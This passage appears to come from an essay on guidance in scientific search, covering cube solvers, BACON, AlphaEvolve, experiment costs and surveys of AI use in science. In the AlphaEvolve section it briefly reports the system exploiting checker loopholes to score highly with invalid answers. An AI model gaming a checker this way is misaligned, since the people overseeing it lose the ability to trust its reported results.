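Griffiths's other example is Go, where experts say that AI moves can seem alien because the goal behind them is hard to see. But no computer can search a game of Go from the first move to every possible ending. AlphaGo learned to estimate which positions are winning from many human lifetimes of simulated play. A good estimate of progress replaced the subgoals, as it did in DeepCube. This suggests that subgoals matter most to a searcher that can't tell whether it is getting closer to its goal.

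*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) describes a puzzle-solving program inspired by the way people move from one idea to the next. The program proposes positions several moves ahead, four for the Rubik's Cube, and searches among those instead of single moves. It learned from random scrambles played backwards, not from people, and it did far better than the same kind of search without subgoals.

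An overlapping team (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) later found in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* that the advantage of subgoals isn't consistent. They compared several methods with and without subgoals, gave them the same estimates of distance to the goal, and counted every position they visited. When the programs learned the cube from reversed scrambles alone, the gap disappeared. When they learned from four different solvers, subgoals won by a wide margin. The solvers' routes varied greatly in length, which made the programs' estimates of distance to the goal unreliable.

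Zawalski and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the estimates. The best subgoal method performed almost as well as before, while ordinary search got much worse and in some cases solved nothing. They explained this with a simplified mathematical model. With perfect estimates, searching one move at a time makes about as much progress per move as searching with subgoals. If the estimates can be off by up to 20 moves in either direction, a single move changes the true distance too little to stand out from the errors, and the search advances only 0.025 moves for every move it makes. The change from a subgoal eight moves away is easier to detect, and progress rises sevenfold, to 0.175 per move.

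Subgoals also helped when there were many options. When Zawalski and colleagues gave the programs 100 copies of every move on the cube, the methods without subgoals fell below a 35% success rate, while those with subgoals barely changed. But subgoals that were too far ahead could hurt performance. On unfamiliar boards of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one program failed badly after the researchers doubled the distance to its subgoals, because predictions that far ahead are more often invalid or unreachable.

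None of this depends on having a human memory. Someone looking for a cancer treatment has poor estimates of how close they are and an enormous number of things to try, the conditions in which subgoals helped machines most. Cancer research is very different from solving puzzles, and a position eight moves ahead is much simpler than a research milestone. Still, I would read Griffiths's claim more narrowly than he states it.

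It holds when a solver has either the resources to plan to the end or a reliable measure of progress, but in much of science a solver has neither.

### How the tests can mislead

The removal test is too easy to pass if you imagine an unlimited computer, because enough computation makes almost every heuristic unnecessary, including ones that no real machine will ever do without. It is more useful to check whether the feature disappears at a realistic budget, such as the $10,000 per target that Claude could spend on designing proteins. The result can change as computing gets cheaper, and change back when people use it to attempt harder problems.

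Convergence has a different weakness: most of today's AI scientists learned from human writing. A language model may break a proof into lemmas because the theorem requires it or because the proofs it was trained on were written that way. Claude's 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem are therefore weak evidence that any prover would need them, especially as people had already found a proof.

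The cube shows how much a teacher can matter. In one experiment, Zawalski and colleagues trained programs on solutions from a solver called Beginner, which works in long, structured stages. The resulting sequences often ran to more than 200 steps. We know the cube doesn't require that many, but for most scientific problems we don't know how many steps are needed. DeepCube is better evidence of what the task requires because it had no human solutions to copy.

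Because models copy human habits, a habit's presence in a model is unreliable evidence that the task requires it, but its absence is still informative. If a model has read about a habit thousands of times, drops it, and goes on making discoveries, that is good evidence that the task doesn't require it. It would also help to track how a model's habits change when developers reward it only for correct results. A habit that the model merely copied should tend to fade if it takes extra effort, while a useful one should persist or grow stronger.

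All four tests can also go wrong if we describe the feature badly. Griffiths (2017), in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, argues that birds and jets have to solve the same problem, keeping an object airborne, and that aerodynamics constrains both. This answers a common objection to studying human minds as a guide to AI, that nobody would build a jet by starting from birds. Someone can learn about aerodynamics from a bird's wing and use it to build a jet, which needs lift as the bird does but doesn't need to flap.

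Lift is a function, and flapping is one mechanism for producing it. A medicinal chemist's hunch also has a function, which is to pick a few molecules from a great many, and its mechanism is a set of patterns learned over a career. A drug-discovery machine also has to pick, but it might use a different mechanism. "Intuition" could refer to either the function or the mechanism, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI "needs intuition".

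Whether a function counts as a requirement of the task depends on how broadly we define it. Every task requires "making progress somehow", so that finding is useless. "Completing one side of the cube first" is so specific that a single program that solves the cube without that step shows it isn't required. Planning can likewise be defined too broadly, as steering toward an outcome, which a thermostat does, or too narrowly, as deliberating the way a human chemist does, which perhaps no machine ever will. Choosing actions by predicting their outcomes is a definition between the two, and it is specific enough that a successful AI scientist could turn out not to do it.

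## How large hypothesis spaces are and how much guidance a search needs

We use the derivation test to check whether a feature of discovery follows from the problem at any realistic budget. Guidance is a good feature to start with because we can calculate how much a search needs.

Suppose a hypothesis space holds *N* candidates, *K* of them are acceptable, and the searcher can afford *T* trials. Unguided search needs about *N*/*K* trials to find an acceptable candidate. If *T* is smaller than that, knowledge has to make up the difference by ruling out candidates before anyone tries them. One bit of guidance is enough knowledge to rule out half the candidates while keeping the good ones. The number of bits needed is about

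log₂(*N*/*K*) − log₂(*T*)

Someone with time to try 1,250 of the 10,000 codes on a bicycle lock needs log₂(10,000/1,250), or 3 bits, of guidance. Knowing one of the four digits would give slightly more than that. If the same calculation for a search gives zero or less, unguided search will probably be enough.

### Molecules and proteins

If a search can test 10¹⁵ (*T*) of 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules (*N*) and only one is a hit (*K* = 1), finding it takes about 199 bits of information. The trials supply about 50 bits, so the other 149 have to come from knowledge. That number of trials is generous, since a thousand computers that each checked a million molecules a second would need almost twelve days to run them. A laboratory that can test 500,000 compounds gets only 19 bits from its trials and needs 180 from elsewhere.

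Chemists disagree about *N*. The figure of 10⁶⁰ usually comes from Bohacek, McMartin and Guida, who in 1996 estimated how many molecules chemists could in principle build from up to 30 atoms of a few common elements. In 2013, Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek extrapolated from the list of 166.4 billion smaller molecules to about 10³³. Ertl had counted combinations of known chemical groups in 2003 and got between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴. The search needs 60 bits of guidance if there are 10³³ molecules, and still needs 30 if there are 10²⁴.

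*K* matters just as much, and we know even less about it. Any molecule that works will do, so if 10³⁰ of the 10⁶⁰ qualify, the guidance needed falls from 149 bits to 50, and if 10⁴⁵ qualify, it falls to zero. But a drug has to reach its target, bind to it, stay in the body long enough and not poison the patient. If only one molecule in a thousand meets each requirement, and the requirements are independent, each one adds ten bits to the guidance needed.

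A search for a protein can need hundreds of bits of guidance or none, depending on how common the acceptable answers are. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of length 100. Finding one particular chain with 10¹⁵ trials would take 382 bits of guidance. Yet in 2001 Keefe and Szostak found working proteins with no guidance about the sequence. They made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and selected the ones that bound to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They found four unrelated families of these proteins and estimated that roughly one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP. Finding a sequence that common takes only 37 bits, and their trials supplied 42.

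| Search, with 10¹⁵ trials | *N* | *K* | Guidance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One drug-like molecule, usual estimate | 10⁶⁰ | 1 | 149 bits |
| One drug-like molecule, 2013 estimate | 10³³ | 1 | 60 bits |
| Any of many drug-like molecules | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰ | 50 bits |
| One protein of length 100 | 10¹³⁰ | 1 | 382 bits |
| Any protein of length 100, if one in 10¹¹ works | 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁹ | none |

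### What more computing buys

Running a thousand times as many trials reduces the guidance a search needs by only ten bits. The world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would reduce it by 2.2 bits if all of that capacity went into trials. At that pace, growth in computing alone would take 68 years to close a gap of 149 bits. The growth would have to stop long before then, because the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Even if every atom tested one molecule per second, testing 10⁶⁰ molecules would take more than 300 years.

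If a search is ten bits short, a thousandfold increase in computing removes the need for any more knowledge, but a search that is 149 bits short would still be about 139 bits short after the same increase. The number of tests a budget can buy depends on what each one costs, which varies enormously between a computer proof and a clinical trial.

### When unguided search succeeds

Small spaces are the easiest case. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes several discoveries that came from listing every possibility. In 1981 he ran all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rules for repeatedly coloring a row of cells according to their neighbors' colors. One of them, rule 30, produced a very complicated pattern, which he hadn't expected from such a simple rule.

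Wolfram later looked for the simplest universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can in principle run any program. The record holder since the early 1960s had 7 states and 4 colors. By enumerating machines, Wolfram found one with 2 states and 3 colors. Just under 3 million machines have that size, so a computer can easily check them all. About 10⁴⁹ machines have 7 states and 4 colors, too many for any computer to have found the old record holder by listing them. Finding the smaller machine was also easier than verifying it, since nobody proved that it was universal until 2007.

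Unguided search also works when acceptable answers are common, as they were for Keefe and Szostak. It can work even in a huge space if the checker gives partial credit. If each dial of the bicycle lock clicked at the right digit, you would need at most 40 tries rather than 10,000. With the same feedback on each position of a protein, 2,000 trials would be enough to find one chain among 10¹³⁰.

The searcher in this case starts with no idea of the answer, and the guidance comes from the checker. In principle, 200 yes-or-no answers can pick out one molecule from 10⁶⁰ if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Testing a single random molecule tells us far less, because the result is almost certainly no, which rules out only that molecule.

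Partial credit doesn't always guide a search well. The amino acids in a protein affect one another, so a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a mediocre protein that no single change will improve. Partial credit also requires a way to judge how close an attempt is to success. A patient's partial recovery is useful evidence about a treatment, but a proof with one false step may bring us no closer to a correct proof.

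### Is there a method that works everywhere?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, show that in one sense no general method can supply the missing bits for every problem. If you average over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all search methods that never repeat a trial do equally well, and none does better than picking at random.

Suppose three molecules, A, B and C, each either work or don't, and all eight possible combinations are equally likely. If you test A and find that it works, four combinations remain. B works in two of them, and so does C. The result therefore doesn't help you choose what to test next, and however you use it, you can't expect to do better than someone who ignores it.

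The theorem counts all eight worlds equally, including those where similar molecules have unrelated results, so it doesn't show that all general methods do equally well in our world. With 10⁶⁰ molecules, nearly all possible worlds are like that. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the result holds for a smaller collection of problems only if the collection includes every reshuffling of the scores among the candidates. If the effects of all medicines were reshuffled among all molecules, moving one atom in a painkiller would be as likely to produce a poison as another painkiller. In our world, similar molecules often have similar effects, so a method that searches near past successes can beat chance on a very wide range of problems.

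The theorem does establish that guidance has to match some regularity in the world. Wolfram demonstrates this on a small scale with neural networks trained on part of a smooth wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring. The networks reproduced the part they were trained on but failed to continue it. Changing the activation function, the basic mathematical curve a network is built from, changed the continuation. Wolfram concludes that there is no "model-less model". A network that appears only to follow the data still has built-in assumptions, and its predictions depend on whether those assumptions fit.

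In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that assumes about as little as possible. It runs every computer program at once and checks whatever they produce. Each program gets a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length. If some program of *l* bits finds the answer in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about 2ˡ × *t* steps, plus the time spent checking. The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory Levin's search is slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor.

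The multiple is impractically large for all but very short programs. It is about a million for a program of 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for one of 100 bits. A search limited to 10¹⁵ steps can't reach programs longer than about 50 bits, or six characters of ordinary text, and very few useful programs are that short.

But that also depends on the language. Suppose someone designs a language with 32 operations that all suit the problem. Each operation takes five bits to write, so a program of ten operations takes 50 bits, and a program of that length might be enough to find a scientific law. Choosing good concepts therefore narrows the search, as ruling out candidates does, so a searcher who inherits good concepts already has guidance.

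### Peirce's argument from lucky guesses

In his Harvard lectures of 1903, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out that a physicist could explain a phenomenon in trillions of trillions of ways, but gets nearly the right explanation after at most a dozen guesses. By the formula above, that takes about 76 bits of guidance. Peirce thought that chance couldn't explain this success, and that the human mind must have a natural tendency to guess correctly about nature, much as a newly hatched chick pecks at food without first considering every possible theory of what to do.

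The argument shows that physicists don't guess at random, but it is weaker as evidence of a special instinct. We remember the guesses that worked, and we don't know how many physicists made a dozen guesses and gave up. Physicists also start with what earlier physicists learned through a great many trials, which Peirce doesn't count. An explanation that only has to be nearly right is also easier to find, because *K* is larger.

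Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI, thought scientific discovery required no special faculty. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argues that scientists use the same kinds of heuristic search as people solving puzzles or choosing chess moves, and that insight is just recognizing something familiar.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguish strong methods, which exploit detailed knowledge of one field, from weak methods, which need little knowledge and work almost anywhere. An expert in a well-understood field recognizes the problem and calculates the answer. They argue that revolutionary science looks more like the work of a novice, because strong methods don't exist yet for a field nobody understands, and scientists there have to try things and backtrack. Weak methods can still do much better than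 blind trial and error, and Simon and his colleagues' main evidence for this was the program BACON.

### BACON finds Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit once, *P*. An early version of BACON found the law from two columns of numbers for three imaginary planets, using the same two rules that led it to the gas law.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
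| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

1. *D* and *P* rise together, so BACON divides them and gets *D*/*P*. The result isn't constant.
2. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. That isn't constant either.
3. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*². The value is 1 for every planet, and a third rule proposes that it always will be.

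BACON treats each new combination the same way as the original measurements, so two rules for multiplying and dividing can reach a law with a cube and a square. Simon and colleagues report that a later version, BACON.4, followed the same steps for the six planets known to Kepler. It also used the same few heuristics to find other laws, including Ohm's law and the law of refraction.

There are 48 expressions that multiply a power of *D* by a power of *P*, using whole-number exponents from −3 to 3 and leaving out the case where both are zero. Two of them are constant, *D*³/*P*² and its inverse. Unguided search would take 16 tries on average to find one of these, and BACON took three. By the formula, its rules provided about 3 bits of guidance.

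That is useful but small, and the rest of the narrowing happened before the program started. Searches for more complicated laws need more guidance, and *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) gives an example. When you mix a kilogram of water at 20 °C with a kilogram of water at 80 °C, you get water at 50 °C. If you use mercury instead of the hot water, the result is only about 22 °C. Joseph Black explained this around 1760 by giving each substance its own specific heat, a measure of how much heat it takes to warm it. The experiments he relied on were some 25 to 35 years old.

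BACON could find Black's law by changing one thing at a time, including the two temperatures, the two masses and the two substances. One version had a built-in assumption that the law treats the two liquids alike, so once it had found how the first liquid's temperature mattered, it could try the same relation for the second, which saved a lot of search. Bradshaw and colleagues also sketched a version with conservation of heat built in. This version would start with the form of the law and use the data only to show that substances differ and to measure by how much. They remark that the law then becomes so obvious that it is hard to see why clever people had such trouble with it.

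The assumption of symmetry is easy to state and works for much of physics, but it is still an assumption about physics that BACON didn't discover.

### Who chose the two columns?

Critics of BACON think that people had done the hard part for it. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, use the program as an example of AI that starts from a description of the problem that people wrote. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes the same objection to such discovery programs in general, saying that their makers knew the answer, so they included only the relevant data and arranged it so that the heuristics would easily find the law.

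Suppose an astronomer has recorded 20 quantities for each planet, such as its brightness and color. There are 190 ways to choose two of them, so knowing that distance and period are the right pair provides 7.6 bits of information, more than twice what BACON's rules contributed. With 100 quantities, it would provide more than 12 bits.

An experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people Kepler's data without telling them what the numbers meant. Four of them found the law and a fifth came close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that BACON's rules resemble how people search for a formula. But the four needed only a laboratory session to find a law that took Kepler years, and they too had started with the right two columns.

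A program can do some of the work of choosing which variables matter. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that this version could discover irrelevant variables and ignore them. But with BACON's method, the number of experiments grows very quickly as variables are added. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) explain in *The Search for Regularity* that the later BACON.6 tried every combination of the values it was given. Three variables with three values each take 27 experiments. Twenty such variables would take almost 3.5 billion, even if 17 of them turned out not to matter.

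BACON.6 also had both kinds of help that people can give a search. It looked for the numbers in a formula such as *y* = *ax* + *b* by starting from nine simple guesses, changing one number at a time by smaller and smaller amounts, and keeping the guesses that fit best. This was easy because guesses got partial credit for how well they fit. But the user had to supply the form of the law, so the program couldn't find a law whose form nobody had suggested.

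### Clean data and rival laws

Albert Heeffer, a historian of science, makes a different complaint about the three imaginary planets. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, he points out that BACON's makers had contrived the numbers to fit Kepler's law exactly, and that other formulas fit them too. One is

*P* = (11*D*² + 85*D* − 36)/60

which gives 1, 8 and 27, as it should. Heeffer asks why BACON didn't find this formula or one like it, and answers that its makers had set up the rules to find Kepler's.

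Data from more planets would settle this case. A formula of this type has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any three points, and fitting them proves little. When fitted to the figures for Earth, Jupiter and Saturn that BACON.4 used, it predicts an orbital period of about minus 28 days for Mercury. Kepler's law has one adjustable number and fits all six planets. But Heeffer is right that BACON's rules favored products and ratios from the start. That preference suits a lot of physics, but it doesn't help with laws that take other forms, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect.

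His example from optics is harder to answer. For many centuries, the standard figures for how light bends when it enters water came from Ptolemy, who worked in the second century. Heeffer shows that they fit a simple formula perfectly. If *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues, both in degrees, then

*r* = 0.825*i* − *i*²/400

The formula that fits Ptolemy's refraction table is not the true law, which says that the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction keep a constant ratio. The formula fits so well because someone had smoothed the figures, making each step half a degree smaller than the last. A program searching this table for a law of nature would have found the pattern created by the smoothing instead. BACON received the sines of the angles as input, so it only had to find that their ratio was constant.

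Kepler studied refraction by drawing a diagram of the light rays, rather than starting from the numbers. He assumed that the ratio of some pair of lines in the diagram would stay constant. Heeffer counts eleven ratios that Kepler considered, all of which failed. Kepler missed the correct ratio, which was in the same diagram. In Heeffer's computer model of this idea, requiring both lines to start from the same point leaves only nine simple ratios to check.

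This case partly supports Peirce. Kepler's assumption narrowed an unlimited number of possible laws to a short list, which is most of the guidance a search could need. But he made eleven guesses without finding the law. He also got the idea of looking for constant ratios from earlier writers on optics, so we don't need to explain his guidance by an instinct for the truth.

### Simon's and Langley's replies

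Simon and colleagues admitted that BACON.4 hadn't discovered anything new to science, and that until such a program did, critics could say its programmers had given it the knowledge it needed. They knew of no formal way to test this objection. The only check was to inspect the program for rules that suited just one discovery, and they judged BACON reasonably free of them.

That is a better defense of the rules than of the data. Langley reports that by about 2000, computers had helped produce numerous new findings that passed review and appeared in scientific journals. Such programs are therefore not limited to finding what their makers already know. But people still often chose the problem and prepared the data, so the objection about hidden guidance remains.

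Simon accepted that you need data a formula could fit before you can find the formula, and compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit. He recalled coming across such data only once in his career. In those data, for example, the second most common word in a book appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. Simon first saw figures like these around 1936 and worked out an explanation in 1954.

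He also replied more generally that choosing variables is itself a search. Scientists search among possible problems, experiments, instruments and ways of representing things, and each search has its own heuristics. Downes notes in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that Simon helped build the program KEKADA partly because BACON did not address where data comes from. KEKADA modeled how the biochemist Hans Krebs chose experiments, and Simon describes it looking for an explanation after a surprising result.

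This makes the choice of variables less mysterious, but the space of possible variables is also large, so searching it requires guidance too. Simon's answer can be repeated at every level, but the information that guides the search at each level still needs a source.

### Where guidance can come from

The need for guidance passes the derivation test whenever *N*/*K* is far larger than the number of trials anyone can run and the checker gives no partial credit. It follows from those numbers without any reference to people, and a faster machine reduces the guidance needed by only a few bits. A chemist or a computer looking for one of a few suitable drug molecules therefore needs guidance. The same calculation shows that a search needs no guidance when the space is small, or when the goal is a protein that only has to bind ATP.

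The derivation doesn't determine what form the guidance must take or where it must come from. Langley lists explicit rules and numerical scores among the forms heuristics can take, and either can supply the same number of bits. BACON received most of its guidance from the people who chose its columns. DeepCube learned its estimates from scrambled cubes, with no human solutions. AM, a mathematics program that Simon and colleagues discuss alongside BACON, started with 115 concepts and hundreds of heuristics that a person had written, and then found prime numbers.

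Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists often get new theories from the tools they use, and that Simon's theory of the mind came from working with computers rather than from data. If they are right, even the idea that discovery is heuristic search came from a process that BACON, which looks for laws in data, couldn't have carried out.

An AI scientist could get its bits of guidance from human writing, its own earlier trials, a checker that gives partial credit, or a simple assumption such as symmetry. The arithmetic is the same for every source, so it can't by itself show that a machine needs a chemist's intuition or has to plan. That would take a further argument that nothing else could supply enough guidance with the resources the machine has.

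## Where AI can replace thought with cheap trials and where it cannot

The more candidates a searcher can test, the less it has to know in advance. In parts of mathematics and programming, testing an answer now takes so little time and money that an AI can propose thousands, most of them bad, and keep the few that work. Nobody can develop a cancer drug that way, because testing each candidate on patients takes years and puts them at risk.

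### The propose-and-check loop

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve both search by writing computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a checker, which here is code that runs a program and scores the result.
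2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The checker scores each new version.
4. The versions with the best scores become the starting points for the next round.

FunSearch altered a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts by a small language model. One of its results was a set of 512 points, no three of them on a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. The previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines, uses stronger language models and needs only thousands of attempts.

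AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the program behind it took 15 mutations to evolve.

Asking a language model for a new idea takes far more computation than scoring one candidate. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for candidates. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and can test millions of candidates in that time. A thousand such programs would test at least a billion candidates in about 28 hours on one processor, or in under an hour and a half on 20.

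The team tried 67 mathematical problems this way. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. For one problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, beating the published record cost only a few dollars in language model use. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

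### The thinking that remains

Good guesses still mattered when trials were cheap. On the overlap problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate answers.

That harder problem was about Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a selection of points from a *q* × *q* grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets for which the number of points left out grew only slightly faster than *q*. Then Georgiev and colleagues told it that leaving out about *q*¹·⁵ points was possible, without saying how, and it immediately began finding such sets. If *q* is about 10,000, *q*¹·⁵ is about a million. The trials took the same compute in both runs, so the whole improvement came from the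 hint about how many points could be left out.

People also have to think about the checker. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between cylinders, which gives partial credit for cylinders that nearly touch, worked better than counting the pairs that touched. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited mistakes in the scoring. For example, if a curve has to stay above zero everywhere but the checker tests only some points, a program can get a high score with a curve that dips below zero between them.

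Georgiev and colleagues spent a few hours at most, on average, preparing each problem, and most of their problems already came with a number to improve. Preparation can take much more work when a problem has no such number. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Their judgment is about one kind of search, and the AI proofs of 2026 show that it doesn't hold for AI in general.

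### What a trial costs in different fields

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI has made conjectures cheap while the tests that could refute them remain slow and costly. It treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions. Fields differ enormously in what a trial costs and how much we learn from it:

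- Formal proof: a computer can usually check a short Lean proof in seconds. A pass is close to conclusive, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means. Without a proof that a computer can check, an expert has to certify the result, as Google Research's *AI as a research partner* points out.
- Code: AlphaEvolve's programs could run for 100 seconds each. A good score shows that a program does well on the checker's tests, which may have loopholes.
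- Simulation: by Anthropic's estimate, Claude's budget of $10,000 per protein target pays for about 2,500 hours on a powerful AI chip. Simulation only predicts what a laboratory will find. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, but only 22% to 35% of its individual designs attached to them.
- Automated chemistry: in 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days, or one every seven hours. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories can mostly do only some chemistry experiments.
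- Experiments on cells: a small screen to find which genes matter in a disease costs over $20,000, according to the Anthropic post *accelerating scientific research*. Laboratories therefore test a few hundred genes that they think are the likeliest.
- Animal and clinical studies: finding out whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice can take two or three years, because mice live that long. For a human drug, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the average at ten years and billions of dollars, though that covers more than the trials themselves.

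The order is only rough, since a detailed climate simulation can cost more than many chemistry experiments.

### When experiments take half the time

Suppose a project takes 104 weeks, with 52 weeks of thinking and 52 one-week experiments. If an AI thinks 100 times faster than the people did, the thinking takes about half a week, but the experiments still take 52 weeks. The whole project is then 1.98 times as fast. If thinking took no time at all, it would be exactly twice as fast.

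In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of a project and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. To do much better, a laboratory has to shorten the waiting, either by running experiments side by side or by simulating them. With thinking 100 times faster in every case, the project changes as follows:

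| How the 52 experiments happen | Total weeks | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 52.5 | 2 |
| One at a time, with simulation replacing 26 | 26.5 | 4 |
| Four at a time | 13.5 | 8 |
| One at a time, with simulation replacing 47 | 5.5 | 19 |
| All at once | 1.5 | 68 |

Running experiments together works well if they are independent, like tests of 52 unrelated molecules. It's harder if each result determines what to try next, because the laboratory would have to run the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance. If each experiment has two possible results, getting through five steps in one week takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments instead of 5. Doing a 52-step project in blocks of five steps would take 313 experiments rather than 52 and make it almost five times as fast. Doing all 52 steps in a single week would take 4.5 quadrillion experiments.

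The simulation figures are for simulations that take no time and are as trustworthy as the experiment. Claude's protein designs were less trustworthy than that, since a laboratory still had to test about three to five for each one that worked. Some experiments also have a minimum length. Google DeepMind writes in its essay that even automated laboratories "cannot rush nature's clock", because cells need time to grow.

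### Getting more from each test

A laboratory can also run fewer experiments by choosing better ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, include this in an economic model of research, where scientific productivity is the product of four terms: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. Better designs make each test more productive. If AI raises the share of tests that succeed from 1% to 10%, the laboratory gets ten times as many successes from the same number of tests.

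That gain is also limited, because a laboratory whose tests already succeed a third of the time can improve only threefold. After that, it has to test faster or more cheaply. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. They cite a similar calculation by the economist Chad Jones, in which automating all mental work, about a third of the economy, raises output by only 50%.

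Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates the most that AI could raise scientific output for the same budget. If AI did everything except physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in computer science and mathematics but only three to four times in biology and chemistry. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), the estimate assumes that researchers in laboratory fields spend about 40% of their hours on hands-on work, compared with about 4% in most other fields. It also assumes that an hour of a researcher's time costs $95 and that AI can replace an hour of mental work for about $6.

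If every result needed a fixed amount of laboratory work, these prices would give laboratory fields only 2.3 times the output. Anthropic's higher figure therefore seems to depend on researchers replacing some experiments with cheap analysis. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model also doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. The real ceiling in an expensive laboratory could be lower as a result.

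Physical work is only one of the obstacles. With today's AI, Anthropic estimates that output could grow 1.41 times in chemistry but only 1.35 times in the arts, which involve little hands-on work. Across 7,262 research tasks, AI's estimated ability correlated at 0.78 with how well a task suits training by trial and error, which depends on things like fast feedback and answers that are easy to check. A historian needs almost no resources to interpret a letter, but no quick test can settle whether the interpretation is right.

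### What scientists report

These models predict that ideas will pile up faster than anyone can test them, and a survey suggests that this has begun. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

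Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) finds something similar in scientists' messages to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the answers to about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise.

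The survey is limited because it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and relied on their own impressions of what had changed. A longer list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily harm a laboratory, which can ignore the new ones if most are poor. But if they are good, the laboratory is missing discoveries because it can't run enough tests.

Google DeepMind's essay gives an example of a good guess. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days, Co-Scientist, the company's team of AI agents, ranked the same explanation first out of five, although Penadés's team hadn't published it. That guess could have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it with experiments.

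The other example is a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. But five drugs are too few to compare Peltz with Co-Scientist. Dividing the same five between them at random would give Co-Scientist both successful drugs 30% of the time.

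### The 2.2 million crystals

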